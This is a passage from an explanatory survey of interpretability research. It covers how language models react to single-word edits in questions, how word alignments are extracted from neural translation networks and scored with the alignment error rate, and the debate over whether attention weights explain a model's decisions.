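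Such questions are odd, and a model might treat "not" as a typing error. Yoon and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna to filter out ungrammatical or ambiguous questions, so Luna had already accepted the questions on which it later repeated its answers. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) tested the typing-error explanation directly by changing one condition in familiar school problems. Scores often fell by more than half. Telling the models that the problem contained no mistakes and to answer it exactly as written helped somewhat, but most of the loss remained.

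If a model gives the same answer after a word in the question is changed, the answer alone doesn't show whether the model overlooked the change or reinterpreted it. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version of the classic puzzle about breeding rabbits in which the first pair is "permanently infertile". A reasoning model considered this condition, dismissed it as trivial, reinterpreted it as "temporarily infertile", and gave the usual solution.

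A changed answer also doesn't prove that a model relied on the edited word in any sensible way. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) found that harmless rephrasings often changed the answers of vision-language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In *Evaluating VQA in Vision Language Models using Cooperative Principles*, Shah, Balaji and colleagues (2026) added needless details to questions about images and had people check that the correct answer stayed the same. Average accuracy losses, relative to the original level, ranged from 4.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% for LLaVA. Testing the effect of one word therefore requires control edits to show how much the answers change anyway.

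Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, used both natural edits and controls. They started from a question that had spread on social media, about whether someone should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommended walking, although the car has to be there. The team wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions in which a small edit reverses the sensible choice. One edit changes "couch" to "lamp", which a person can carry. At least four of five human raters had to agree on the right action for each version.

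Ten models chose the more demanding option, such as driving, in 80% to 100% of trials where it was necessary and in 12% to 39% of trials where it wasn't. Human raters chose it in 10% of the trials where it wasn't necessary. Adding an irrelevant clause made almost no difference, but a clause of similar length that stated the hidden constraint helped the weaker models. Current models therefore usually respond to a single decisive word, but sometimes they choose the cautious option regardless. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in every trial that required the demanding option, but in 19 of the 100 cases where the edit had made that option unnecessary, it still usually chose it.

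Li and colleagues also varied the distance in the car wash question from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured the strength of seven open-weight models' preference for walking. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near. In every model, the preference for walking weakened as distance increased, in much the same way for both trips. Needing to bring the car to the car wash only shifted the whole curve towards driving. In six models the shift was too small to make them recommend driving over short distances.

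The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving at every distance, so the rule "if the car has to be there, the answer is 'drive'" would match all of its answers to this question. But its preference for driving grew with distance, and under that rule distance shouldn't matter. It gave the right answer over short distances because it only weakly preferred walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a modest shift toward driving was enough.

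## How are word alignments read out of a translation network?

A question classifier gives one answer per text, but a translation network produces its translation one word at a time. A word alignment links each of those words to its counterparts in the source sentence. The statistical translation systems that preceded neural networks required alignments, but neural systems work without them, so anyone who wants an alignment from a neural system has to extract it.

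### Why older systems needed alignments

A statistical system learned from a large collection of sentences paired with their translations. Most sentences occur only once in such a collection, so the system had to break them into parts that recur, and the pairs don't indicate which word translates which. Li (2022), in *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning*, explains that these systems therefore treated the alignment as a hidden variable. With F for a French sentence, E for its English counterpart and a for an alignment,

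Pr(F | E) = Σₐ Pr(F, a | E),

where the sum runs over every conceivable alignment.

The system could learn the alignments from the sentence pairs alone. Suppose there are two pairs, "la maison" with "the house" and "la fleur" with "the flower". At first, each French word is equally likely to come from either English word in its pair. But "the" occurs in both pairs, so its probability is split among three French words, with half going to "la" and a quarter each to "maison" and "fleur". The probability for "house" is split equally between "la" and "maison". On the next pass, "maison" is therefore twice as likely to come from "house" as from "the", and further passes widen the gap.

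GIZA++, which Och and Ney developed, uses more elaborate versions of this calculation that also account for word order and how many words each word tends to produce. After aligning its whole collection, a statistical system counted which phrases corresponded and stored the results in a table. In Li's example of such a table, German "europa" becomes "europe" with a probability of 0.887 and "european" with 0.054. Alignment mistakes carried over into this table, and Och and Ney (2003), in *A Systematic Comparison of Various Statistical Alignment Models*, note that translation quality depended directly on the quality of the alignment.

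A neural translation system has no such table. The network's encoder turns the source sentence into a list of numbers for each token. Its decoder produces the translation one token at a time from those numbers and the tokens it has already produced. Training adjusts all the weights together to make the correct next token more probable, and no step requires links between words. Attention began as a soft kind of alignment, though. Li counted more than 20 uses of "alignment" and only three of "attention" in the paper by Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio that introduced attention.

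Alignments still have practical uses. For example, if a word is bold in the original document, a program needs the alignment to make the right word bold in the translation.

### Scoring an alignment

Researchers test an aligner against links that people have drawn by hand. Och and Ney warn that correspondence between words is subjective, especially in idioms and free translations. Annotators therefore often distinguish sure links, which an alignment must contain, from possible links, which it may contain. Every sure link also counts as possible. If A is the set of proposed links, S the sure links and P the possible links, the alignment error rate is

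AER = 1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|).

Suppose an aligner proposes 4 links for a sentence with 3 sure links. Two of the proposed links are sure and a third is only possible. Sure links also count as possible, so 3 of the 4 are possible. The AER is 1 − (2 + 3)/(4 + 3) = 1 − 5/7, or about 0.29. The wrong link and the missed sure link both raise the AER. Most papers give the AER as a percentage, which here is 29%.

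Fraser and Marcu (2007), in *Measuring Word Alignment Quality for Statistical Machine Translation*, found a flaw in this formula. Suppose two aligners each propose 100 links for a text with 100 sure links. The first finds 50 sure links, and its other 50 are wrong. The second finds only 25 sure links, plus 50 that are merely possible. Both have an AER of 0.5, although the second missed three quarters of the sure links. An aligner can also get a good score by proposing a few safe links. In Fraser and Marcu's French–English experiments, AER explained only 16% of the variation in translation quality.

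The flaw disappears if annotators mark only sure links, as in *Crowdsourcing Piedmontese to Test LLMs on Non-Standard Orthography* (2026). AER is then 1 minus the F1 score. The standard French–English collection, by contrast, has 4,376 sure links and 19,222 possible ones. This probably helps explain why error rates for French are so low, and it means they aren't directly comparable with those for other languages.

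Researchers make the network produce the human translation, one token at a time, and record its internal values, because the network's own output usually differs from the translation that people aligned. If a word consists of several tokens, a link to any of them counts as a link to the word. Researchers usually extract links from two networks, one for each translation direction, and combine them. Keeping only the links that come from both networks avoids many errors but misses correct links, so researchers often add neighbouring links that come from only one network.

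### The largest attention weight

The simplest way to extract an alignment is to link each word of the translation to the source word with the largest attention weight. But a decoder with six layers and four heads per layer has 24 sets of weights, and the result depends heavily on which ones are used. In *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment*, Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero (2019) averaged all heads in all layers and got an alignment error rate (AER) of 50.9 for German–English. In *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019) averaged the heads in the last layer and got 42.3.

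Garg and co-workers found in 2019 that the second-to-last layer worked best. *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports an alignment error rate (AER) of 28.1 for that layer, against 39.8 for an average over all layers. Garg and co-workers chose the layer by its score on the test sentences, which gives this method a slight advantage.

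Ding and colleagues point out that even in the best layer, the attention weights can't depend on the next output word, because the network computes them before it picks that word. Suppose a network is translating "un livre rouge" and has produced "a". It could continue with "red", for "a red book", or with "book", for "a book that is red". The weights are the same in both cases, so the largest weight can't be on "rouge" for "red" and on "livre" for "book".

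Some weight also goes to tokens that don't correspond to anything. Li reports that Ferrando and Costa-jussà found the largest weight is often on the final full stop or the end-of-sentence marker when a word can be predicted from the translation so far, as "gentlemen" can after "ladies and".

### Gradients, with and without noise

A gradient doesn't have the problem with "red" and "book", because one can compute it for either word. Ding and colleagues use the simplest attribution score, value times gradient, and add it up over the embedding of source word i for each target word j:

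score(i, j) = Σ_d w_{i,d} × ∂p(tⱼ)/∂w_{i,d}.

Here w_{i,d} is the d-th number in the embedding, and p(tⱼ) is the probability of the target word. Each target word is linked to the source word with the highest score. To make the scores more stable, they average them over 30 copies of the sentence, each with random noise (standard deviation 0.15) added to the embeddings. This technique, SmoothGrad, comes from work on images.

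They trained three kinds of network on 0.4 to 1.9 million sentence pairs per language pair. They then forced the networks to produce the human translations of 508 German–English, 447 French–English and 248 Romanian–English sentence pairs whose words people had aligned. The table gives the AER with both directions combined.

| Network and method | German–English | French–English | Romanian–English |
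|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional: attention | 37.5 | 22.0 | 39.1 |
| Convolutional: plain gradient | 26.8 | 11.9 | 29.8 |
| Convolutional: averaged gradient | 22.3 | 8.5 | 27.2 |
| LSTM: attention | 36.9 | 25.8 | 40.9 |
| LSTM: plain gradient | 38.6 | 30.4 | 42.8 |
| LSTM: averaged gradient | 23.7 | 13.8 | 32.0 |
| Transformer: attention | 42.3 | 33.8 | 43.3 |
| Transformer: plain gradient | 77.4 | 74.5 | 71.0 |
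| Transformer: averaged gradient | 29.0 | 15.3 | 32.7 |

The plain gradient works well for the convolutional network and very badly for the transformer. Ding and colleagues give two possible reasons, both based on the fact that a gradient measures the slope at a single point.

One possible explanation is that the transformer's output changes direction over very short distances. For example, the function x + 0.02 sin(100x) rises by about 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and the ripple never moves it by more than 0.02. But its slope, 1 + 2 cos(100x), swings between −1 and 3, so the plain gradient has the wrong sign at many points even though x increases the output overall. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 spreads the copies over several ripples, so the average slope of 30 copies will usually be between 0.5 and 1.5.

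The other reason is saturation, which also affected the function in the section on attribution that rises until x = 1 and is flat afterwards. When a network is almost certain of a word, its output is similarly flat. Adding noise helps only if some of the noisy copies land where the output still changes. For that function, about a quarter of the copies fall below 1 when x = 1.1, and the average gradient is about 0.25, but when x = 2 practically none do, and the average remains 0.

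Averaging alone doesn't improve alignments. When Ding and colleagues averaged the transformer's attention weights over the same noisy copies, the AER for German–English rose from 42.3 to 48.6. They also tested an older score by Jiwei Li and co-workers, which averages the absolute values of the gradients and so ignores their signs. Its AER was 43.7 without noise and 30.3 with it. The size of the transformer's gradients thus seems to carry some information even without averaging over noisy copies, while their signs are mostly uninformative.

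Reliable signs help an aligner avoid linking a word to one that it makes less likely. In one sentence, the German word "nur" ("only") had no counterpart in the English translation. The older, unsigned score was high for "nur" and "should", but the signed score was strongly negative, which means that "nur" made "should" less likely. With the convolutional network and averaging, the signed score had an AER of 22.3 for German–English, compared with 39.3 for the unsigned score.

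The amount of noise matters too. In an example with the transformer, too little noise left the scores erratic, and a standard deviation of 0.3 made the alignment almost random. Ding and colleagues chose their settings using 30 of the German–English test pairs, so the 29.0 is slightly too favourable. But the same settings also worked for the other languages and when the networks produced their own translations. For those translations, the reference was the set of links from an automatic aligner, and the transformer's AER for German to English was 26.6 with averaged gradients, compared with 50.2 with attention.

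Much of the apparent advantage of gradients over attention comes from using the transformer's last layer for the comparison. Attention in the second-to-last layer scores 28.1, about as good as the averaged gradient's 29.0. For French–English, the figures are 16.0 and 15.3, and for Romanian–English they are 30.9 and 32.7.

### Integrated gradients and word removal

Sundararajan and colleagues had applied integrated gradients to translation two years earlier. Their LSTM system translated "good morning ladies and gentlemen" as "Guten Morgen Damen und Herren". For each output token, they scored every input token against a baseline in which all embeddings were zero except those of the start-of-sentence and end-of-sentence markers. Most of the score for "und" went to "and", and most of the score for "Morgen" went to "morning".

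They showed only this sentence and gave no error rate. The sentence is also easy, since both versions have five words in the same order. A program that simply linked each word to the one in the same position would align it perfectly.

Removing words is a more direct test. In *Leveraging Neural Machine Translation for Word Alignment*, Zouhar and Pylypenko (2021) delete a source word or replace it with an unknown-word token, then measure how much the log probability of each target word falls. If removing "maison" lowers the probability of "house" from 0.8 to 0.1 and that of "the" from 0.9 to 0.85, the scores are ln 0.8 − ln 0.1 = 2.08 and ln 0.9 − ln 0.85 = 0.06, so "maison" is aligned with "house".

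Word removal can miss a link when the remaining words make up for the missing one. After "Damen und", a network might produce "Herren" even without "gentlemen" in the source. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, a word-removal method by Xintong Li and co-workers has an AER of 34.4 for German–English, worse than both the averaged gradient and the second-to-last layer's attention.

Zouhar and Pylypenko got better results from a cruder method. It gives the network a single source word as if it were a whole sentence and measures the probability that the translation is a given target word. It does this for every pair of words and links the pairs with the highest probabilities. For Czech–English, its alignment error rate (AER) was 0.31, against 0.36 for a method that hides one word in each of the two sentences and 0.38 for fast_align, a statistical aligner. The network was never given the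 full sentences, so the method worked like a bilingual dictionary. A low AER is therefore not evidence that a method has detected what the network did with a particular sentence.

The methods also differ in how much computation they need. Reading attention weights takes a single run of the network. Removing each token in turn from a 20-token source sentence takes 21 runs. The averaged gradient needs 30 noisy copies, far fewer than the hundreds of steps that integrated gradients can take on a translation network.

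### Reading attention one step later

Chen and colleagues found that attention weights give much better alignments for a word when they are read at the step where the decoder takes the word in, rather than the step where it puts the word out. At each step, the decoder takes in the word it has just produced and puts out the next one. In the example, it takes in "a" and puts out "red", then takes in "red" and puts out "book". Earlier methods aligned "red" using the weights from the first of these steps, while Chen and colleagues use those from the second. At the second step "red" is an input, so the weights can differ from what they would have been if the decoder had produced "book" instead of "red".

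This works only in some layers. For German to English, the AER in layers one to six was 31.5, 22.7, 20.9, 55.7, 80.5 and 81.5. The lower layers still mainly represent the word just received, while the upper ones prepare the next word. Averaging all the layers would worsen the result, giving an AER of 45.5 for both directions combined.

To choose a layer without human alignments, Chen and colleagues trained one network for each translation direction and compared the two networks' links on sentences outside the test set. They tried all 36 pairs of layers, one from each network. The links agreed best when both came from the third layer, which was also the best layer on the test set.

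To further support their explanation, they trained a small network to recover words from the decoder's activations. It identified the incoming word more than 98% of the time in every layer, but the outgoing word at most 83.5% of the time in any layer.

With both directions combined, using the weights from the later step lowered the alignment error rate (AER) for German–English from 28.1 to 17.9, about the same as GIZA++'s. However, the network computes these weights after it has picked the word, so they can't have influenced that choice.

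### Layers trained to align

Another option is to add a component to the network. Zenkel and colleagues put one extra attention layer on top of a finished translation network, froze the rest, and trained the new layer to predict the next word. Unlike most transformer layers, the new layer doesn't pass its input on along with its output, so it has to predict the word entirely from a weighted average of information about the source words. This pushes it to give more weight to the source words that help with the prediction. The alignment error rate (AER) for German–English was 27.1 with the new layer, compared with 50.9 with averaged attention.

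The new layer still computes its weights before the word is known. Zenkel and colleagues therefore adjusted the weights afterwards, separately for each word, to make the actual word more probable. Three adjustments lowered the AER to 21.2. Starting from random weights instead gave an AER of 61.3, so the adjustments can improve a reasonable alignment but can't find one from scratch.

Chen and colleagues also trained an extra component to imitate the links from their later-step method. It makes the network 1.4% larger and leaves the translations unchanged. The table gives AERs from their comparison, with both directions combined.

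| Method | German–English | French–English | Romanian–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | 39.8 | 21.2 | 32.7 |
| Word removal | 34.4 | 23.1 | 35.6 |
| Averaged gradient | 29.0 | 15.3 | 32.7 |
| Attention, second-to-last layer | 28.1 | 16.0 | 30.9 |
| Extra layer with adjusted weights | 21.2 | 10.0 | 27.6 |
| Attention, third layer, one step later | 17.9 | 6.6 | 23.9 |
| GIZA++ | 17.8 | 6.1 | 26.0 |
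| Extra component trained on later-step links | 15.4 | 4.7 | 21.2 |

Differences of two or three points in AER may not mean much, since Zenkel and colleagues measured 21.4 for GIZA++ on the same German–English test set for which Chen and colleagues report 17.8.

Better alignments also modestly improved translations when Chen and colleagues used them to decide where to insert prescribed dictionary translations. From German to English, the BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one, was 32.3 without the dictionary, 33.7 when ordinary attention determined the places, and 34.8 when the trained component did.

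### Aligners that compare embeddings

The most accurate aligners today mostly use a multilingual encoder, a network that gives words with similar meanings similar embeddings across languages, and link the words whose embeddings match. They don't extract anything from a translation system's decoder, and they work on any two texts, whether a person or a machine translated them. They can therefore align a translation system's output, but they don't explain how the system produced it.

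*OmniAlign* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical model with 0.3 billion parameters. The model computes a similarity for every pair of source and target tokens. It then converts the similarities into shares, once across all target tokens for each source token and once across all source tokens for each target token. It links two tokens if both shares exceed 0.001.

Suppose the similarities for "the house" and "la maison" are as follows:

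| | la | maison |
|---|---|---|
| the | 7 | 1 |
| house | 2 | 9 |

Each share is proportional to the exponential of the similarity. "The" gives "maison" a share of 0.0025, but "maison" gives "the" only 0.0003. "La" gives "house" 0.0067, but "house" gives "la" only 0.0009. Each wrong pair passes the threshold in one direction but not the other, so only the two correct links remain.

OmniAlign first learns to guess hidden words in about 9 million pairs of texts and machine translations, then trains on links it has predicted itself, and finally trains on human alignments. Its AER for Chinese–English fell from 43.0 before this training to 19.6, 14.3 and 8.5 after the three stages. Once the model has trained on human alignments, however, the earlier stages make little difference for ordinary sentences. Leaving out the first stage raised the final AER only from 8.5 to 8.7.

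The following AERs come from the same paper.

| Aligner | Chinese–English | German–English | French–English | Romanian–English | Japanese–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIZA++ | 35.1 | 20.6 | 5.9 | 26.4 | 48.0 |
| SimAlign (2020) | 21.6 | 16.6 | 7.5 | 22.3 | 46.6 |
| AccAlign (2022) | 11.5 | 12.1 | 2.8 | 16.9 | 36.8 |
| OmniAlign (2026) | 8.5 | 11.0 | 2.7 | 16.7 | 29.6 |
| BinaryAlign (2024) | 4.8 | 7.8 | 1.9 | 7.4 | 14.3 |

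SimAlign uses an existing encoder without further training. BinaryAlign, which treats alignment as a series of yes-or-no decisions, has the lowest alignment error rate (AER) for all five language pairs, but it needs a separately trained model for each pair. It is also much less accurate on longer texts. When Yang and colleagues joined five Chinese–English test samples, BinaryAlign's AER rose from 4.8 to 22.8, while OmniAlign's rose from 8.5 to 8.6. With 50 samples joined, OmniAlign's AER was 12.6.

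These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Chen and colleagues, because Yang and colleagues trained on 300 of the 508 German–English sentence pairs and tested on the other 208.

A translation network can also supply the embeddings. In *TransAlign*, Ebing, Goldschmied and Glavaš (2025) pass the source sentence and its translation separately through the encoder of NLLB, a multilingual translation network, and compare the resulting embeddings. They don't use the decoder, so the network doesn't translate anything. Without training on alignments, TransAlign had an AER of 17.7 for German–English and 6.8 for French–English, slightly worse than AccAlign's 16.4 and 5.2 under the same conditions. When they ignored function words such as "the" and "of", TransAlign was the best of three aligners for six of eight language pairs.

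The main remaining use of word alignment, according to Ebing and colleagues, is to carry labels from one language to another, and function words matter little for this. For example, a program might mark the names of people and places in an English translation, then use the alignment to mark the same names in the original. After both had trained on alignments, TransAlign averaged an F1 score of 78.3 on this task across 28 languages and AccAlign averaged 76.8, a difference that an AER counting every word equally would not have predicted.

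The best layer varies between encoders, as it does with attention. TransAlign works best with the last layer, and OmniAlign uses the seventh of twelve. *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026) reports that alignments from the older SONAR encoder improve steadily with depth, but suggests that the newer encoder's training may make its later layers less suitable for comparing words.

Statistical aligners remain useful for languages that an encoder hasn't learned. For Piedmontese, a language of northern Italy, the statistical aligner eflomal did better than SimAlign, whose encoder's listed training data did not include Piedmontese.

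Whole documents are harder to align than sentences because names, conjunctions and punctuation recur throughout and match in the wrong places. In *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints*, Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2026) narrow the search by dividing the table of similarities into four blocks, discarding those that don't match well, and dividing the rest into smaller blocks until they reach single tokens. Averaged over three encoders, this lowered the AER from 0.412 to 0.326. A simpler method that looks for each word at about the same relative position in both documents failed for English–Japanese. With one of the encoders, its AER was above 0.72, compared with 0.602 for no restriction.

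Wastl and colleagues also asked a general language model, GPT-5.4-mini, to list the links, with one example in the prompt. For single English–French sentences, its AER was 0.185, compared with OmniAlign's 0.027 on part of the same collection. For whole documents, its AER was at least 0.935 in all six language pairs, so almost none of the links were right. The model was small and had no training on alignments, so the result is weak evidence about what larger models could do.

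## Does a correct alignment show how the network translated?

The alignment error rate (AER) compares an aligner's links with links drawn by people, who marked which words mean the same thing. A network may produce a word for other reasons. In "the bank of the river", "bank" could be translated into French as "banque" or "rive", and "river" determines which is correct. An explanation that ranks "river" above "bank" for the word "rive" could describe the network correctly, yet the AER would count it as an error.

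*Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) uses two common terms for this difference. An explanation is plausible if it fits human intuition, and faithful if it reflects how the network reached its decision. The AER measures plausibility, and only for words that have a counterpart. Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation*, give the example of a Chinese sentence about crowded airfields and delayed flights. Its English translation contains "as a result of", which the annotators left unlinked because it matches nothing in the Chinese. Such words make up between 4.7% and 9.2% of the translations in three test sets, and the AER can't score any explanation of why the network produced them.

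### Good translations with misplaced attention

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, compared the attention of recurrent translation networks with the links from fast_align, a statistical aligner. The source word with the most attention was also the one fast_align had chosen for 77.2% of translated words from English to German, and for 72.5% to 78.0% between English and Czech or Russian. From German to English, the two matched for 14.9%. In their example sentence, every link was off by one position, although the network translated well. fast_align's own mistakes are unlikely to explain such a gap between two directions of the same language pair.

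Koehn and Knowles knew of no intuitive explanation. One possibility is that a recurrent encoder spreads information along the sentence, so that each position holds information about its neighbours as well as its own word. The network could then get information about "maison" from the position next to it. An attention weight shows which position the network read from, but the information it used may be about a different word.

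Attention weights can't explain why the network chose one word over another, even when they fall on the correct source word, because the decoder computes them before it picks a word, as Ding and colleagues pointed out. In *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) compared these weights with those from one decoding step later in a German-to-English transformer. The alignment error rate (AER) was 47.7 for the earlier weights and 29.8 for the later ones. They still used the earlier weights to study the network's decisions, despite the higher AER, because the later ones mainly show how well the network can match a word it has already received to the source.

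### The full stop as an off switch

In that network, 60.6% of the alignment errors in the best layer were links to the final full stop or the end-of-sentence marker. Ferrando and Costa-jussà argue that these links, which look like noise, occur where the network makes little use of the source sentence.

The argument depends on what a head does with its weights. Its output is

z = Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ,

where αⱼ is the attention weight of source position j, and vⱼ is a list of numbers, called a value vector, that the head computes from that position. In every head, the value vector of the end marker was almost zero. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its weight to the end marker and 0.1 to "Kollegen", whose value vector has a length of 10. The output then has a length of about 1, whereas it would be 10 if "Kollegen" had all the weight. The decoder adds this output to what it has already computed from the translation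 so far. When the output is small, the next word depends mostly on the preceding English words.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà trained five networks from different random starting weights. Four used the end marker in this way, and the other used the full stop.

Adding slight noise to the embeddings of the German words, and separately to those of the English words already produced, showed how much each affected the probability of the next word. "Gentlemen" after "ladies and" depended heavily on the English words. The network splits the name "Burtone" into three tokens. The first depended almost entirely on the German words, while the later ones also depended on the earlier ones. Across the whole test set, the network put more than half of its attention on the final tokens for 49.1% of prepositions and similar words, 24% of nouns and 6.8% of numerals. This makes sense, since a reader can often guess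 a preposition, but rarely a number, from the words before it.

Setting the final tokens' weights to zero and linking each word to the source word with the most remaining attention lowered the AER from 47.7 to 39.3. The links became more plausible but probably less faithful, because they now connect "gentlemen" to a German word that had little effect on it.

The evidence that attention "largely explains" the predictions, in the words of the paper's full title, has limits. The word-by-word comparison between attention and the effects of noise covers one sentence, and the networks translated only from German to English. Ferrando and Costa-jussà also didn't report what happens to a translation when the network can't give weight to the final tokens. That experiment would directly test whether these tokens work as an off switch.

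### The trouble with forcing a translation

Most alignment tests make the network produce a human translation, which can distort the result. One German sentence in the test set begins with "Herr Kommissar". The human translation starts with "Commissioner", but the network's own starts with "Mr". If researchers force "Commissioner", the attention weights at that step still come from a network that was about to produce "Mr". A large weight on "Herr" would fit "Mr" but count as an error under the annotators' links. A gradient avoids this mismatch because researchers can compute it for "Commissioner", but it then explains a word that the network wouldn't have produced.

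The size of the distortion is hard to measure. When Ding and colleagues let their convolutional network translate freely from German to English, its AER fell from 38.5 to 27.4 with attention and from 27.3 to 13.7 with averaged gradients. But forcing wasn't the only difference between the two tests. The network's own translations were often more literal and so easier to align, and their reference links came from an automatic aligner instead of people. Ding and colleagues also used entropy to measure how widely the attention was spread over the source words. It was 2.09 with forced translations and 2.00 with free ones, a gap they describe as minimal. However, attention could shift from "Kommissar" to "Herr" without changing its spread, so this comparison doesn't rule out a larger distortion.

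They advise against using word alignment to rank attribution methods. A wrong link may mean the network never learned the correspondence, the method failed to recover it, or the correct link is ambiguous. They suggest tasks with a clearer answer, such as subject–verb agreement, where the verb's form has to depend on the subject.

### Predicting the network's choice from the selected words

Li and colleagues evaluated explanations without using word links marked by people. For each word that the translation network produces, an explanation method selects one source word and one word from the translation so far. They trained a second network, the proxy, to predict the translation network's output from these two words alone. The more accurate the proxy's predictions, the more information the selected words carry about that output.

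The score is the proxy's perplexity, exp(−average of ln q), where q is the probability the proxy gives to the word the network chose. A perplexity of 5 means the proxy is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely words, so lower is better. Li and colleagues call this a measure of fidelity, although it doesn't measure how often the proxy and the network choose the same word. The table gives their results for transformers trained on the larger datasets.

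| Method | Chinese–English: perplexity, AER | German–English: perplexity, AER |
|---|---|---|
| Word removal | 7.7, 32.7 | 5.4, 34.1 |
| Size of the gradient | 16.5, 49.3 | 15.1, 48.1 |
| Attention | 27.3, 42.1 | 17.0, 48.7 |
| Embedding times gradient | 263.5, 79.2 | 194.7, 73.5 |

Word removal has the best scores throughout. For Chinese–English, attention has a better AER than the size of the gradient but a worse perplexity, so choosing between them by AER would favor the method that reveals less about the network's choices. The last row gives results for the plain gradient, without the averaging over noisy copies that this method needs to work well for transformers.

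The comparison somewhat disadvantages attention, because the other three methods make their selection after the network has chosen a word, and the selection can reveal that word. If word removal selects "rouge", that is strong evidence that the network chose "red". A proxy may also use the selected words differently from the original network. A low perplexity therefore shows that the selected words are enough to predict the network's choice, but not that the network relied on them.

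These proxies also help to separate the effect of forcing the earlier words of a translation from the effect of forcing the word under study. In a smaller German–English experiment with word removal, the proxy's perplexity was 4.7 when the preceding words came from the network and 5.5 when they came from a human translation. Perplexity rose to 23.3 when the proxy had to predict the human translator's next word instead of the network's. Forcing the earlier words thus seems to matter much less, although some of the rise was inevitable because the proxy had been trained only to predict the network's words.

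Li and colleagues point out that each selection is also a kind of translation rule, which gives the next word of the translation based on one source word and one earlier word of the translation. From about 167,000 sentence pairs, word removal produced 1.62 million different rules, and 1.25 million of them occurred only once. Few of the rules describe how the network translates in general.

### Is attention an explanation?

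Doubts about attention extend beyond translation. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) examined recurrent networks that classify texts, answer questions or judge whether one sentence follows from another. They first checked whether attention ranks words in the same order as other measures of importance. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. For film reviews, attention's average agreement was 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with the effect of removing each word. In a simpler network, where each position holds only its own word, the agreement with gradients rose to about 0.65. This fits the idea that recurrent networks mix information between positions.

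Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and left the rest of the network alone. In one negative review, much of the weight was on "waste". They found other weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the output stayed at 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006. They concluded that highlighting "waste" as the reason for the answer would be misleading. But when a network had classified a patient's record as showing diabetes, shuffling the weights often changed the output a lot, probably because a few words decide such cases.

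Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had picked the alternative weights separately for each text. In a real network, trained components compute the weights, and perhaps no trained network would compute these alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also questioned whether every task needed attention. When they gave all words equal weight, the F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task, but by less than 0.01 on two news tasks. Shuffling the weights on those news tasks is therefore not a useful test.

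To address their own objection, they trained complete networks to imitate the original network's outputs while making their attention as different from the original's as possible. This worked on all four of the remaining tasks. For film reviews, the imitator's F1 was 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, and its attention differed by 0.405 on a scale with a maximum of about 0.69. A network with quite different attention can therefore give nearly the same answers.

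Finally, they tested whether the original weights contain useful information. They trained a simple network that scores each word without using its context and combines the scores using weights supplied from outside the network. The table shows the network's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film comments | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
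| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Imitator | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights beat both equal weights and the weights the simple network learned itself. The imitator's weights were much worse on three of the four tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention captures something meaningful about the words, though they warn against treating it as the only faithful explanation. Their test supports that conclusion only in a limited sense, because it shows that the weights pick out words that are useful for the task, and a word can be useful even if this particular network didn't rely on it.

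Neither side tested translation. Attention must matter more in translation than it did in the news tasks, because a translation transformer's decoder receives the source sentence only through its attention heads. But the attention weights can still be misleading, as with the links to the full stop, because a weight's effect also depends on the value vector it multiplies.

### Translation heads in language models

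A general language model has no separate encoder. The instruction, the source sentence and the translation form one text, and a head can give weight to any earlier part of it. AlignAtt4LLM (2026) obtains alignments from such models by picking eight heads for each language pair according to how well they match another model's alignments. Most of the attention falls outside the source sentence, so one has to compare only the weights inside it to get a link. If a head puts 0.15 on "maison", 0.05 on the other source words and 0.8 elsewhere, the link goes to "maison", which has three quarters of the attention on the source, even though most of the head's input came from outside the source. Because the heads were picked for matching given alignments, a good match on similar sentences is no evidence that the model depends on those heads.

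Switching heads off gives more direct evidence. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, studied the translation of single words, mainly with LLaMA-2-7B. A typical prompt gives an English word followed by the Chinese name for Chinese, and the model completes it with the translation. In a contrasting prompt, the word "Nothing" replaces the language name. The team copied each head's activation from the contrasting prompt into the normal one and measured how much the score of the correct word changed. Fewer than 5% of the heads changed it by more than 1%. Switching off these heads, by replacing their activations with averages from the contrasting prompts, greatly reduced English-to-Chinese accuracy. Switching off random heads changed accuracy by no more than about 2%.

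Some of the important heads attended mainly to the source word, others to the language names and punctuation, and others to neighbouring tokens. The first group's attention resembles an alignment, but each prompt contains only one word to translate, so there was no other source word these heads could have attended to by mistake. The heads also account for only part of the computation, since replacing the activations of the ordinary units in the last layer changed the correct word's score by up to 70%.

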